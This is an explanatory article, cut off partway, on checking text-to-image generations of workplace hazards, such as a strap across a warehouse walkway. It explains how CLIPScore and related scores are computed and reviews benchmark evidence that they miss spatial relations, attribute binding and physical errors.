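# Validating text-to-image generations for safety analysis: why prompt-alignment scores miss compositional and physical errors

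## What a generated hazard image has to get right

A text-to-image model produces an image from a written description, called a prompt. Safety researchers use these models to make pictures of dangerous situations, such as a chemical spill in a laboratory or an unguarded hole in a floor, because photographs of real ones are scarce. They use the pictures to train hazard detectors, test AI models that look for danger, and teach workers.

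Some generated images contain errors, so researchers need a way to check them. The usual check is a prompt-alignment score, a single number for how well an image matches its prompt. The best known, CLIPScore, compares the whole image with the whole text. An image can score high even if it lacks what makes the scene dangerous or shows a scene that could not physically exist.

"Safety" also has a different meaning in work on image generators. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) uses the word for the risk that a model produces violent or sexual pictures, or convincing forgeries. Filtering such content is separate from validating a hazard image, which means checking whether the picture shows the intended danger in a form that could really occur.

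### Why researchers generate hazards

There are many written accounts of accidents. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) draws on a US reporting system that collects about 500,000 injury narratives a year from roughly 100 hospitals. *Scene Graph-Guided Generative AI Framework for Synthesizing and Evaluating Industrial Hazard Scenarios* (Acharjee, Ratul and colleagues, 2025) uses 89,068 severe injury reports published by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace regulator. These reports describe what happened and what the injury was, but they don't include a picture of the scene a few seconds before the accident.

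Real photographs of hazards are hard to get. *Generative AI for Visualizing Highway Construction Hazards Through Synthetic Images* (Neece, Smetana and Khazanovich, 2026) points out that anyone who sees a worker doing something unsafe should intervene rather than take a picture, and companies are reluctant to release the images they have. According to *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision–Language Models* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), building a large set of real laboratory hazard images would mean staging unsafe set-ups under the supervision of safety staff, which would be expensive and carry some risk, and there is a fair chance that the institution would refuse. The study's real photographs, which came from the web, showed 13 hazardous scenes and 8 safe ones.

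Some household hazards also can't be staged ethically. *TSHA* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a large collection of questions about household hazards, uses mostly real images, but it uses generated ones for open flames, water touching electrical equipment, collapsing structures and children within reach of something dangerous.

### The strap on the walkway

Suppose the prompt is "A yellow plastic strap lies across a warehouse walkway. A worker carrying a box walks towards it." Plastic strapping left on the floor is a recurrent cause of injury in the OSHA reports. It is also hard to draw, because the danger depends entirely on a thin strip of plastic that takes up very little of the picture.

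The danger in this scene comes from the strap's position across the path of someone who may not be able to see the floor. Straps, boxes and workers are common in warehouses, and none of them is dangerous by itself. The relation that turns such ordinary things into a hazard is called the hazard-defining relation. Chakraborty and colleagues found a laboratory example when they tested an AI model as a judge of their images. The model treated any scene containing a biohazard waste container as hazardous, although such containers belong in laboratories and only storing the waste improperly is a hazard.

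Several tools for checking images depend on a few basic concepts, and the strap scene is enough to explain them.

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or an image, so that a computer can calculate how similar two of them are. One common version of CLIP, the model behind CLIPScore, turns the prompt into 768 numbers and the image into another 768. *A Survey on Quality Metrics for Text-to-Image Generation*, by Hartwig, Engel and colleagues, describes these lists as compressed information of a fixed size. An image of a crowded warehouse therefore gets the same number of values as an image of an empty room.

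A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. In visual question answering (VQA), a researcher gives the VLM an image and a question, such as "Is the strap on the floor?", and records either its answer or the probability it assigns to "yes".

A scene graph describes a scene as objects with attributes (the nodes) joined by relations (the edges). In the example, the nodes are a strap (yellow, plastic), a walkway, a worker and a box, and the edges are "strap lies across walkway", "worker carries box" and "worker walks towards strap". Chakraborty and colleagues also give each object a physical state and an inherent hazard, and they separate these from what has actually gone wrong, so a beaker can have the attribute "breakable" without being broken.

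### Five kinds of error

An image generated from the strap prompt can fail in at least five ways.

| Error | What the image shows | Does it contradict the prompt? | Could the scene exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing object | A worker, a box and a clear walkway, with no strap | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong attribute | The strap is grey, or made of cloth | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong relation | The strap is coiled on a shelf beside the walkway | Yes | Yes |
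| Physical error | The strap hovers above the floor, or merges with the worker's boot | Barely, or not at all | No |
| Cancelled hazard | The strap lies across the walkway, but a barrier closes the walkway off | No | Yes |

An image has a compositional error when it contains the right things but gives them the wrong attributes, relations or counts, such as two workers where the prompt has one. Some errors fit more than one category. For example, a yellow strap drawn with no thickness looks like a painted floor marking, which is normal in a warehouse, so the error could reasonably be called either a wrong attribute or a missing strap.

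These errors are common when the model gets only a plain description. Chakraborty and colleagues first generated laboratory scenes from captions and found that the images left out critical objects and scrambled the layout. Across 20 hazardous scenarios, human checkers accepted only 35% of the images as a match. Twenty scenarios is a small sample, but a failure rate near two thirds is hard to attribute to chance.

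The cancelled hazard differs from the other errors because the image contains everything in the prompt and something more. The extra element can also be introduced before the image is generated. When Acharjee and colleagues had a language model expand short hazard descriptions into full scenes, it sometimes added a "wet floor" sign next to the spill, which turned an unsafe floor into a managed one. Additions can also create a second, unintended hazard. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore required the visible hazards to match the intended ones exactly, so an extra hazard counted as a failure, just as a missing one did.

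### Which errors spoil which use

For training, the worst errors are those that make the label false. Suppose a researcher labels every image from the strap prompt "trip hazard", but in a third of them the strap is coiled on a shelf. A detector trained on this set learns to flag straps wherever they are. Images with a barrier across the walkway would teach it to flag hazards that somebody has already dealt with.

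Physical errors harm training less obviously, because the label may still be correct. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), a study of vehicle detection, describes removing images with merged vehicles or physically impossible camouflage. The worry there is that a detector will learn the generator's mistakes, which real photographs do not contain. If every dangerous strap in the training set has a slightly melted edge, the detector may learn to look for melted edges. It would then score well on generated images and badly on images from a warehouse camera.

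Generated images are still worth using. Kim and Yi (2024), in *Image generation of hazardous situations in construction sites using text-to-image generative model*, made 3,585 images covering 27 kinds of construction hazard and trained a detector on them. It reached a mean average precision of about 64%, a standard measure that rewards a detector for finding objects and penalises false alarms. Chakraborty and colleagues trained small VLMs on generated laboratory scenes, using a method that also makes the model write out a scene graph before it answers, and tested them on their 13 real photographs of hazards. The best model recognised one hazard before training and seven afterwards, which is encouraging, but 13 photographs are too few to support a firm conclusion.

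When researchers test a model on generated images, they may blame the model for faults in the images. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with handwritten digits. Suppose a generator is used to produce a 9 that a classifier will misread. If the result is a real 9, the misreading is the classifier's fault. But the result may be a valid digit that people no longer read as a 9, which makes the expected answer wrong, or a scribble that is not a digit at all. The test software records a failure in all three cases. In the warehouse example, the coiled strap corresponds to the digit that is no longer a 9, and the strap that has merged with a boot corresponds to the scribble.

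Running the test will not by itself reveal a bad image. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) points out that deep learning systems accept any input of the right dimensions, valid or not. An animal classifier will return some animal for a picture of a car. Bad test images can also inflate a model's score. A model that answers "hazard" for every warehouse is marked correct on the coiled strap, while a model that correctly answers "safe" is marked wrong.

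Whether generated videos show the intended risks affects how far one can trust published comparisons. Jindal and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-5, then a leading model, was 40% less accurate at recognising risks in generated videos than in written scenarios. If many of the videos did not show the risks, that gap partly reflects the video generator's errors rather than GPT-5's ability. Jindal and colleagues had five people annotate each video and dropped the videos on which the annotators disagreed too much, which makes it a good deal safer to attribute the gap to GPT-5 than if they had used the raw output.

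Some errors matter less when an image is used for teaching. People who see a strap floating a few centimetres off the floor will probably recognise that the picture is flawed and still understand the hazard. Whether the strap is grey or yellow doesn't change the lesson. But Neece and colleagues warn that an inaccurate image could leave workers with a false idea of what hazards look like. The errors to worry about here are objects in the wrong relation to each other and details that remove the hazard. A trainee who sees a properly closed walkway presented as a violation learns something false about barriers. The highway safety reviewers in Neece and colleagues' study often accepted odd surroundings as long as the hazard itself was right.

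So the same image can be good enough for a training slide and unfit for a detector's training set.

### Unsafe scenes and implausible scenes

Hazard images are awkward to check because they should look unsafe but still be plausible. A plausibility check has to keep an image of a shelf leaning over a bed, which is unsafe but could easily happen. It has to reject an image in which the shelf passes through the bed, because that arrangement is implausible and it makes no sense to ask whether it is safe.

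Jindal and colleagues discarded videos that violated the laws of physics but kept those that showed danger, because the five- to ten-second clips were meant to show a situation turning from safe to unsafe. Yu and colleagues likewise audited physical plausibility separately from the correctness of the hazard label. Their two auditors passed 98.5% and 99.0% of a sample of generated images as plausible, and found faulty labels in 1.1% and 4.3% of a sample drawn from the whole collection. The plausibility rates are high, but the faults that disqualified an image were mostly gross ones, such as collage-like compositions, severe tearing and impossible geometry, so an image of a strap hovering slightly above the floor might well have passed.

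Physical errors are hardest to distinguish from real hazards when objects are in mid-air. A box with nothing under it is a physical error in most warehouse scenes, but below a tilting shelf it is a falling box, which may be the hazard the image was meant to show. A rule that rejects every unsupported object would discard these accidents too, and a single frame can't show whether the box is moving. Any checker that has learned what normal scenes look like could also misclassify accidents as physically impossible because they are rare.

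### What the prompt leaves out

Prompt writers seldom mention physics, and human readers fill in the missing details without noticing. The strap prompt leaves out that the strap must touch the floor along its length, that the worker's boots and the strap are separate objects, and that the box needs hands under it.

An image can therefore match every word of its prompt and still be impossible. The picture where the far end of the strap merges with the worker's boot still shows a yellow plastic strap lying across a walkway and a worker with a box walking towards it, as the prompt requires. The hovering strap is only a little easier to catch, since "lies" suggests contact with the floor, but a checker would have to interpret that verb strictly to detect the error.

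Hartwig and colleagues divide image quality into compositional quality, meaning how fully the image reflects the prompt, and general quality, which includes realism and beauty. An image can be high on one and low on the other, as with a convincing photograph of the wrong scene. Physical validity doesn't fit neatly into either category. The prompt doesn't spell it out, so a measure of compositional quality has nothing to compare it with. Measures of general quality often come from models trained to imitate people's ratings of how real or attractive a picture looks, and a merged boot in the corner of an attractive, well-lit warehouse image may not lower the score much.

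The usual way of generating an image also does not guarantee that the scene is physically possible. Many text-to-image models start from random noise and refine it step by step, guided by the prompt. They learn from existing images what straps and boots tend to look like, but the procedure does not calculate weight or contact. A check for physical errors therefore needs its own requirements, such as that solid bodies do not pass through one another and that a resting object touches whatever it rests on.

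## How CLIPScore and similar scores are computed

Most prompt-alignment scores rely on a model that has learned which captions belong with which images. CLIPScore uses CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP's training explains what the score measures well and why its values are hard to interpret.

### How CLIP learns to match images and captions

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) consists of two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into an embedding, a vector with several hundred dimensions. CLIP then scales each embedding to a length of one, so only its direction matters. The cosine similarity of two such vectors is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

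Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two encoders together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. They first tried training a model to predict the exact words of each caption, but it learned slowly because people describe the same picture in many ways. Predicting only which caption went with which image was far more efficient.

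Training runs in batches of 32,768 image–caption pairs. The computer calculates the cosine similarity of every image with every caption in the batch, about a billion combinations, of which only 32,768 are real pairs. It then adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of the real pairs and lower that of the others. This is contrastive training. The quantity that training tries to make small is the loss, and for a batch of N pairs its image-to-text half is

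$$L_{\text{image}\to\text{text}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(x_i\cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_i\cdot y_j/\tau)}$$

Here x_i is the embedding of the i-th image, y_j is the embedding of the j-th caption, and τ is the temperature, a number learned during training. The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the correct caption among the N captions in the batch. The text-to-image half instead uses the probability of the correct image for each caption. The full loss is the average of the two halves.

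*Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang et al., 2022) reports a final temperature of 1/100 for CLIP, so small differences in cosine similarity change the model's probabilities a lot. Suppose the right caption has a cosine of 0.30 with its image and all 32,767 wrong ones have 0.20. The model then assigns the right caption a probability of about 40%. If the right caption's cosine rises to 0.35, the probability is 99%, so raising it further adds little.

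The loss therefore rewards CLIP only for distinguishing an image's caption from the other captions in the batch. If the others describe birthday cakes and football matches, CLIP can identify the strap picture's caption from the words "strap" and "warehouse" alone. The batch will hardly ever contain a caption that describes the same strap coiled on a shelf, so training seldom requires CLIP to tell those two captions apart.

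Adding 0.1 to every cosine in the batch doesn't change the loss, because the extra factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. Training therefore doesn't determine what a cosine of 0.3 means on its own.

### From a cosine to CLIPScore

*CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) grades captions that software has written for photographs by comparing each caption directly with its photograph. The usual methods at the time compared each caption with several human-written ones, which are expensive to collect. Researchers who evaluate text-to-image models use the same calculation to score a generated image against a fixed text.

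For a text embedding c and an image embedding v, the score is

$$\text{CLIPScore}(c,v) = 2.5\times\max(\cos(c,v),\,0)$$

A toy example with three numbers per embedding shows the arithmetic. Suppose the image embedding is (3, 4, 0) and the text embedding is (−1, 2, 2), before scaling to unit length. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives −3 + 8 + 0 = 5. The embeddings have lengths 5 and 3, so their cosine is 5 ÷ 15, or about 0.33. The CLIPScore is 2.5 times the cosine, or about 0.83. The steps are the same for real embeddings, which have 512 numbers in the version of CLIP that Hessel and colleagues used.

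The constant 2.5 makes the scores easier to read. Hessel and colleagues never saw a negative cosine in their data, and the values ran from roughly 0 to 0.4, so multiplying by 2.5 spreads them over about 0 to 1 without changing how the images rank. They also warned that the constant suits only the version of CLIP they used, since a larger version might produce a different spread.

That version shrinks every image to 224 by 224 pixels before encoding it. A strap ten pixels wide in a 1,024-pixel image ends up about two pixels wide, so resizing may remove some of the evidence for a trip hazard.

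### What a score of 0.75 means

Papers report the same cosine similarity on different scales. According to *Faster Diffusion* (2023), typical values are around 0.75 for researchers who multiply it by 2.5 and around 0.3 for those who don't. *Modest-Align* (2025) instead divides it by the temperature and finds that the pairs in four common image–caption datasets cluster around 30. Scores of 0.3, 0.75 and 30 can therefore describe equally good matches.

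Knowing the scale isn't enough to interpret a score, because unrelated pairs also score above zero. Liang and colleagues examined 5,000 photographs with their captions and found that CLIP puts images and texts in two separate regions of its embedding space, a separation called the modality gap. The centres of the two regions are 0.82 apart, on a sphere where the maximum distance between points is 2. This gap helps explain why even a perfect caption gets a cosine far below 1.

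The embeddings inside each region are crowded together. Liang and colleagues report an average cosine of 0.47 between pairs of images and 0.51 between pairs of texts. These figures allow a rough estimate of the average cosine between an arbitrary image and an arbitrary caption. The squared distance between the regions' centres equals the sum of the two within-region averages minus twice the average across regions. If all three figures describe the same embeddings, the average across regions is (0.47 + 0.51 − 0.82²) ÷ 2, or about 0.15. An unrelated caption would then have a CLIPScore of nearly 0.4.

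Researchers disagree about what causes the gap. Liang and colleagues attribute it to each encoder's random initial weights, which put images and texts in different places before training, and to contrastive training, which keeps them apart. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists competing explanations, including too little training and biased training data. It also cites two attempts to narrow the gap after training, both of which sometimes made the model worse at its other tasks. The gap is still common in models of this type, according to *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026), so anyone using the scores has to work around it.

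The workaround is to compare each image's score on its own prompt with a baseline, its scores on prompts that belong to other images. The result depends heavily on which other prompts are used. Suppose the strap image has a cosine of 0.31 with its own prompt and 0.15 with a prompt about a cat on a sofa. The image is clearly on topic. But if it also gets 0.30 with "a yellow plastic strap is coiled on a warehouse shelf", the researcher can conclude that the image shows a strap and a warehouse, but can learn almost nothing about the hazard from the score.

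*FINEMATCH* (2024) is a collection of captions with small deliberate errors, and their average CLIP score with their images is between 0.30 and 0.35. *Modest-Align* reports about the same score for ordinary correct pairs, if its temperature is also 1/100. The comparison is loose because the two works used different images, but a fixed pass mark of 0.30 would let many wrong images through.

### What the token limit cuts from an accident report

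CLIP's text encoder reads a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words). Radford and colleagues put the limit at 76, while later work generally gives 77. Common practice is to drop any tokens past the limit.

The useful length may be much shorter. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-CLIP*, collected 200 similar city photographs with long captions, fed CLIP more and more of each caption, and measured how often it picked the right photograph. Accuracy improved only slowly beyond 20 tokens. They attribute this to CLIP's training captions, most of which were short, leaving the later positions in the text encoder poorly trained. Their modified model kept improving as the captions got longer, so the later words did contain useful information, even if captions tend to put the main things first.

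The 17-word strap prompt just about fits into 20 tokens, but accident descriptions are usually too long. Neece and colleagues had a language model turn an OSHA report into a scene with three layers: the infrastructure, the worker's activity and the hazard. In one example, the first two layers take 77 words to describe a highway intersection and a worker walking in a ditch beside it. The hazard layer then describes two vehicles colliding and one veering off the road. If someone gave CLIP this whole prompt, the collision would fall outside the limit, and a picture of the worker in the ditch with no collision could still get a top score.

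The original reports pose a similar problem. Acharjee and colleagues note that these reports typically include the sequence of events leading to the injury, and a chronological account reaches the dangerous moment late.

Several fixes for CLIP's 77-token limit exist, but none is complete. Zhang and colleagues kept CLIP's first 20 text positions, stretched the other 57 fourfold to reach 248 tokens, and trained the model further on a million long captions, which improved retrieval with long captions by about 20%. But *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) found that between 22% and 40% of its long captions exceeded even 248 tokens. *β-CLIP* (2025) notes that training on long captions can also make a model worse with short ones. *A Picture is Worth More Than 77 Text Tokens* (2023) judges from earlier research that splitting the text and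 averaging the embeddings of the pieces would not work on descriptions averaging 1,279 tokens.

*Clipstral* (2026) lists several newer encoders that still cut off long texts, including SigLIP 2, whose limit is only 64 tokens. For hazard images, the simplest precaution is to score the image against a short sentence that describes the hazard.

### Related scores

CLIPScore has several relatives, and papers often report them side by side.

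| Score | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | One image and one prompt | A number from 0 to 2.5, in practice mostly below 1 |
| BLIP image-text matching | One image and one prompt | The probability that the two match |
| PickScore and HPS | One image and one prompt | A number that predicts which image people would choose |
| ImageReward | One image and one prompt | A rating learned from people's rankings of images |
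| FID | A set of generated images and a set of reference images | A distance between the sets, where lower means more alike |

BLIP is a model that Salesforce researchers released in 2022. CLIP encodes the image and the text separately, then compares them with a single cosine similarity. In BLIP's matching component, the text encoder attends to different parts of the image while it processes the words, and the component then classifies the pair as a match or not. It is also trained more often on wrong captions that resemble the right one. It is slower than CLIP because every new pairing of image and text needs a separate run. Some papers use "BLIP" for a different procedure, in which the model captions the image and software compares that caption with the prompt.

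PickScore, HPS (Human Preference Score) and ImageReward are trained on human preferences. Developers showed people images made from the same prompt and recorded which they preferred. PickScore and HPS are versions of CLIP fine-tuned on those choices, while ImageReward is BLIP with an added component that outputs a rating. People prefer images that match the prompt, but they also prefer attractive ones, so each score combines both. An attractive image of a walkway without the strap could score higher than a dull one with the strap in place.

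Some image-generation methods use these scores to choose their output. For example, ImageSelect generates several candidates and keeps the one with the highest ImageReward score. A high ImageReward score is then weak evidence that the image is correct, because the method selected the image for that score.

FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) works differently from the others. A network called Inception, trained to classify photographs, converts each image into a list of numbers. For the reference set and the generated set, a program then calculates the mean of these lists (μ) and their covariance (Σ), which describes how the numbers vary together. The distance is

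$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

where r stands for the reference images, g for the generated ones, and Tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The prompt appears nowhere in this formula. Shuffle all the prompts so that every image has the wrong one, and FID doesn't move. It also gives no verdict on any single image, and it needs a good supply of reference photographs, which is exactly what hazard researchers lack.

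### What the scores do well

CLIPScore is fast to compute. In 2021, Hessel and colleagues scored about 4,000 image–text pairs a minute on one consumer graphics card. At that rate, scoring the 3,585 construction images that Kim and Yi generated would take less than a minute.

CLIPScore is also good at catching off-topic images. In one of Hessel and colleagues' tests, each photograph came with two human-written captions, one of them wrong, and CLIPScore gave the higher score to the caption people preferred 99% of the time. When both captions were correct, it did so only 56% of the time, not much better than chance. A harder test changed one noun in a correct caption, such as "motorcycle" to "bicycle". The original caption scored higher in 87% of cases, which makes CLIPScore useful, though not fully reliable, for finding images in which the main object is wrong.

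CLIPScore did much worse on news captions, agreeing with people 65% of the time, while simple word-matching methods reached over 90%. Those captions often contain facts nobody could see in the picture. Accident reports contain such facts too. For example, the highway prompt has a worker "performing a usual task", and no image can show that the task is usual.

CLIPScore makes sense as a first filter for hazard images. It can remove pictures that don't show a warehouse and roughly rank the rest for a person to review.

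### Agreement with human ratings

In 2023, Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues tested 26 text-to-image models for the HEIM benchmark (*Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*) and had at least five crowdworkers rate each image. CLIPScore had a correlation of 0.42 with human ratings of how well the image matched the prompt, and FID had a correlation of 0.59 with ratings of realism. Lee and colleagues called the overall correlation between automatic and human measures weak. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because the images were so poor. No model averaged more than 3 out of 5 for realism, while real photographs averaged 4.48.

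By then newer scores were appearing, many of which break the prompt into questions and ask a VQA model to answer them. *What makes a good metric?* (2024) found that these VQA-based scores correlate only weakly with CLIPScore, so they may well measure something CLIPScore misses. It also found serious weaknesses in every score it tested, including too little reliance on what the image shows.

Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues (2025) make a more detailed comparison in *Evaluating the Evaluators*. They calculated how closely each of 12 scores reproduced the human ranking of 2,400 generated images that people had rated. The table gives some of the correlations. VQAScore, in the last row, is one of the newer scores computed by asking a model questions.

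| Score | Colour | Position in 2D | Position in 3D | Other relations | Complex prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| PickScore | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| HPS | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| ImageReward | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| VQAScore | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

CLIPScore did not rank first or second in any of the eight categories that Kasaei and colleagues tested. Similar scores are not reliably better, though, and PickScore is worse in every column here. The newer score has a large lead on colour and complex prompts, but it trails HPS and ImageReward on 3D position, such as whether a ball is inside a box. The position columns matter most for hazards, and the highest figure in them is only 0.53.

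Kasaei and colleagues also tried to predict the human ratings from all 12 scores at once. CLIPScore contributed positively in only one category, relations such as a man holding a guitar. The scores overlap a good deal, so the exact weights are not very reliable, but adding CLIPScore to the other 11 probably helps little. The images came from older generators, such as Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2. Newer generators make fewer crude mistakes, and I expect the subtle ones that remain to be harder to rank with any of these scores.

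### Street scenes

All this assumes images similar to those CLIP was trained on. In *Learning to Generate Semantic Layouts*, Park, Yun and colleagues (2023) found signs of a problem when they generated street scenes in the style of Cityscapes, a set of 3,475 urban images. They raised the guidance scale, which makes a generator follow its prompt more closely. CLIP scores should have risen too, but for one model they rose and fell inconsistently.

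Park and colleagues suspected that the images were too unlike CLIP's training data. That data is not public, so they used a large set of everyday photographs as a stand-in and plotted CLIP's average embedding for several datasets. The averages for faces and general scenes were close to the average for everyday photographs, while those for Cityscapes and another driving dataset were far from it. For the street scenes, they replaced CLIP scores with the share of things named in the prompt that a separate model could find in the image.

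The evidence is only suggestive. Park and colleagues did not check the street-scene scores against human ratings, and they say only that the gap may be large enough to make the score unreliable. Their prompts were also unusual, since each just listed the things in the scene, such as poles, sidewalks and traffic signs. CLIP might handle such lists badly regardless of the image.

Still, hazard images often imitate specialised views, such as those from a warehouse camera or of a highway work zone, and CLIP may not score them accurately. An easy test is to score real photographs from the same kind of place and check whether correct captions reliably score higher than wrong ones.

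## Why one similarity number loses relations between objects

The captions in a CLIP training batch nearly always describe different things, so a list of objects is usually enough to pick out the right one. If an encoder reduced the strap prompt to "strap, walkway, worker, box, warehouse", the prompt would still score higher for its image than almost every competing caption, and learning who carries what would hardly lower the loss further.

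In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) scrambled the words of every caption in two standard photograph collections and measured how well CLIP and three similar models still matched captions to photographs. Most of the models lost only a little accuracy. The same was true when the researchers left the captions intact but cut the photographs into pieces and rearranged them. CLIP's training task, matching captions to images, therefore hardly requires word order or layout.

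This shows that CLIP could ignore relations and still perform well. Researchers test whether it does ignore them by keeping the objects fixed and changing only how they relate.

### Tests that change only the relation

Subramanian, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *ReCLIP*, tested CLIP on computer-generated scenes of coloured spheres, cubes and cylinders. CLIP had to choose between a correct phrase, such as "a blue sphere to the left of a red cylinder", and the same phrase with the relation (left, right, in front or behind) reversed. Six versions of CLIP scored between 43% and 53%, where guessing gives 50%. In a control test, where the wrong phrase named an object that wasn't in the scene, they scored between 90% and 96%. So CLIP could usually recognise the objects in these scenes, but not the spatial relations between them.

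Subramanian and colleagues also reversed the test, giving CLIP one phrase and two images, and it scored 49–52%. This setup is closer to validating generated images, where the prompt stays the same and the images differ.

Winoground, a test that uses photographs, has 400 cases, each with two images and two captions that contain the same words in a different order. According to *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025), models like CLIP do only slightly better than chance on it. But some cases also need common sense or knowledge of the world, so trouble with relations may not be the only cause of a low score.

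Yuksekgonul and colleagues built ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order), a much larger test with more than 50,000 cases. Its relation questions swap the two objects, as in "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". Its attribute questions swap properties, and its order questions mix the original caption with four scrambled versions. What'sUp, a 2023 benchmark, includes photographs of object pairs in which one object is on, under, left of or right of the other.

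The table gives results for ViT-B/32, a common version of CLIP. The ARO and SugarCrepe figures come from Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, and the What'sUp figure from Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*

| Test | Wrong options | Chance | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCLIP's test, two phrases | The opposite relation | 50% | 48% |
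| ReCLIP's test, two images | An image that doesn't fit the phrase | 50% | 49% |
| ARO, relations | The two objects swapped | 50% | 63% |
| ARO, attributes | The two properties swapped | 50% | 63% |
| ARO, word order | Four scrambled captions | 20% | 48–60% |
| What'sUp | Three other relations | 25% | 32% |
| SugarCrepe, swaps | A fluent caption with parts swapped | 50% | 62% |

SugarCrepe addresses the objection that a model could reject some of the wrong captions in earlier tests without using the picture. For example, a model that has learned enough English could reject "The grass is eating the horse" because it is a strange sentence. SugarCrepe instead uses wrong captions that are fluent and make sense.

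*Readout Blindness* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters by pairing every caption with an unrelated image and scoring again. In a test that swaps who does what to whom, LLaVA-1.5, a VLM, scored 93% with the right images and 89% with unrelated ones, so its high score is very weak evidence that it used the image. CLIP scored 73% with the right images and 41% with unrelated ones, so it was clearly using information from the image beyond a list of objects.

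Choosing between a "left" caption and a "right" caption is a cleaner test because neither sounds odd. With unrelated images, all five models that Li and colleagues compared fell to about 50%, but CLIP also scored 50% with the matching images.

### Newer encoders

Most of these tests date from 2022 and 2023, but the problem has persisted through several generations of encoders. In *Discarded or Unreachable?*, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026) tested ten encoders, including three sizes of SigLIP 2, which Google released in 2025. They gave each encoder one caption and two What'sUp photographs of the same objects. When the caption described left or right, the encoders preferred the correct photograph 50.2% of the time on average.

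Another test searched 118,287 everyday photographs and compared each correct photograph with others that showed the same two kinds of object with the relation between them reversed. The correct photograph scored higher in 51–53% of comparisons.

Hazards depend more often on whether an object is on or under something than on whether it is to the left or right, and the results for "on" and "under" vary more. On the What'sUp photographs, accuracy for these two relations ranged from about 50% to 73%, depending on the encoder. Some of that accuracy may come from cues other than position, such as whether the object is resting on a chair. For "above" and "below" in the large collection, accuracy was only 50–53%.

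Li and colleagues got much the same result from nine model families, including SigLIP 2 and three versions of CLIP that other researchers had fine-tuned to handle composition. All nine scored between 48% and 52% on telling left from right. BLIP's matching component, which processes the text and image together, scored 50–51%, so replacing CLIPScore with BLIP matching would not solve this problem.

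### The argument that no such space can work

Kang and colleagues argue that better training can never make a space like CLIP's represent basic content correctly and also handle attribute binding (which property belongs to which object), spatial relations or negation.

Write i(x) for the embedding of an image of object x, t(x) for the embedding of its name, and i(x, y) for an image of two objects. All embeddings have length one. For basic content, Kang and colleagues require an image of x and y to be more similar to the name of x than to the name of any absent object z:

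$$i(x,y)\cdot t(x) > i(x,y)\cdot t(z)$$

For attribute binding, they require that swapping two attributes changes the embedding. If x has attribute a and y has attribute b, then

$$i(x_a,y_b)\cdot i(x_b,y_a) < 1$$

A yellow strap with a brown box must have a different embedding from a brown strap with a yellow box.

The proof begins by working out where i(x, y) should go. Kang and colleagues place it where it is as similar as possible to i(x) and i(y), and as dissimilar as possible to the embeddings of all other objects. That means maximising

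$$i(x,y)\cdot\Big(2\,i(x)+2\,i(y)-\sum_{\text{all objects } k} i(k)\Big)$$

If there are many objects and their embeddings point in all directions, the embeddings sum to nearly zero. This gives the central lemma, that the best embedding for two objects together, i(x, y), is the sum of their separate embeddings, i(x) + i(y), scaled to length one.

Next they add attributes. A yellow strap should still be close to other straps, so its embedding is the strap's embedding with a small shift towards the word "yellow":

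$$i(x_a) = (1-\delta)\,i(x) + p\,t(a)$$

Here δ is small and p is the size of the shift. If straps and boxes are equally associated with yellow, p is the same for both. Adding up the two objects gives

$$i(x_a,y_b) \propto (1-\delta)\big(i(x)+i(y)\big) + p\,t(a) + q\,t(b)$$

where q is the shift for the other attribute. The result is strap plus box plus yellow plus brown, whichever object has which colour. The two embeddings are identical, which contradicts the binding requirement.

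Kang and colleagues make a similar argument about relations. They allow the relation a small extra component, then derive a contradiction when that component also has to represent where the objects are in the frame. For negation, they conclude that "not a chair" must point in the opposite direction from "chair". This puts "not a chair" closer to "penguin" than to "not a penguin", even though many pictures contain neither a chair nor a penguin.

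### Where the proof is too strong

The requirements are inequalities, but the lemma assumes an optimum. An embedding can satisfy them without being at the exact point that Kang and colleagues calculate, and with a small departure from that point it can encode order.

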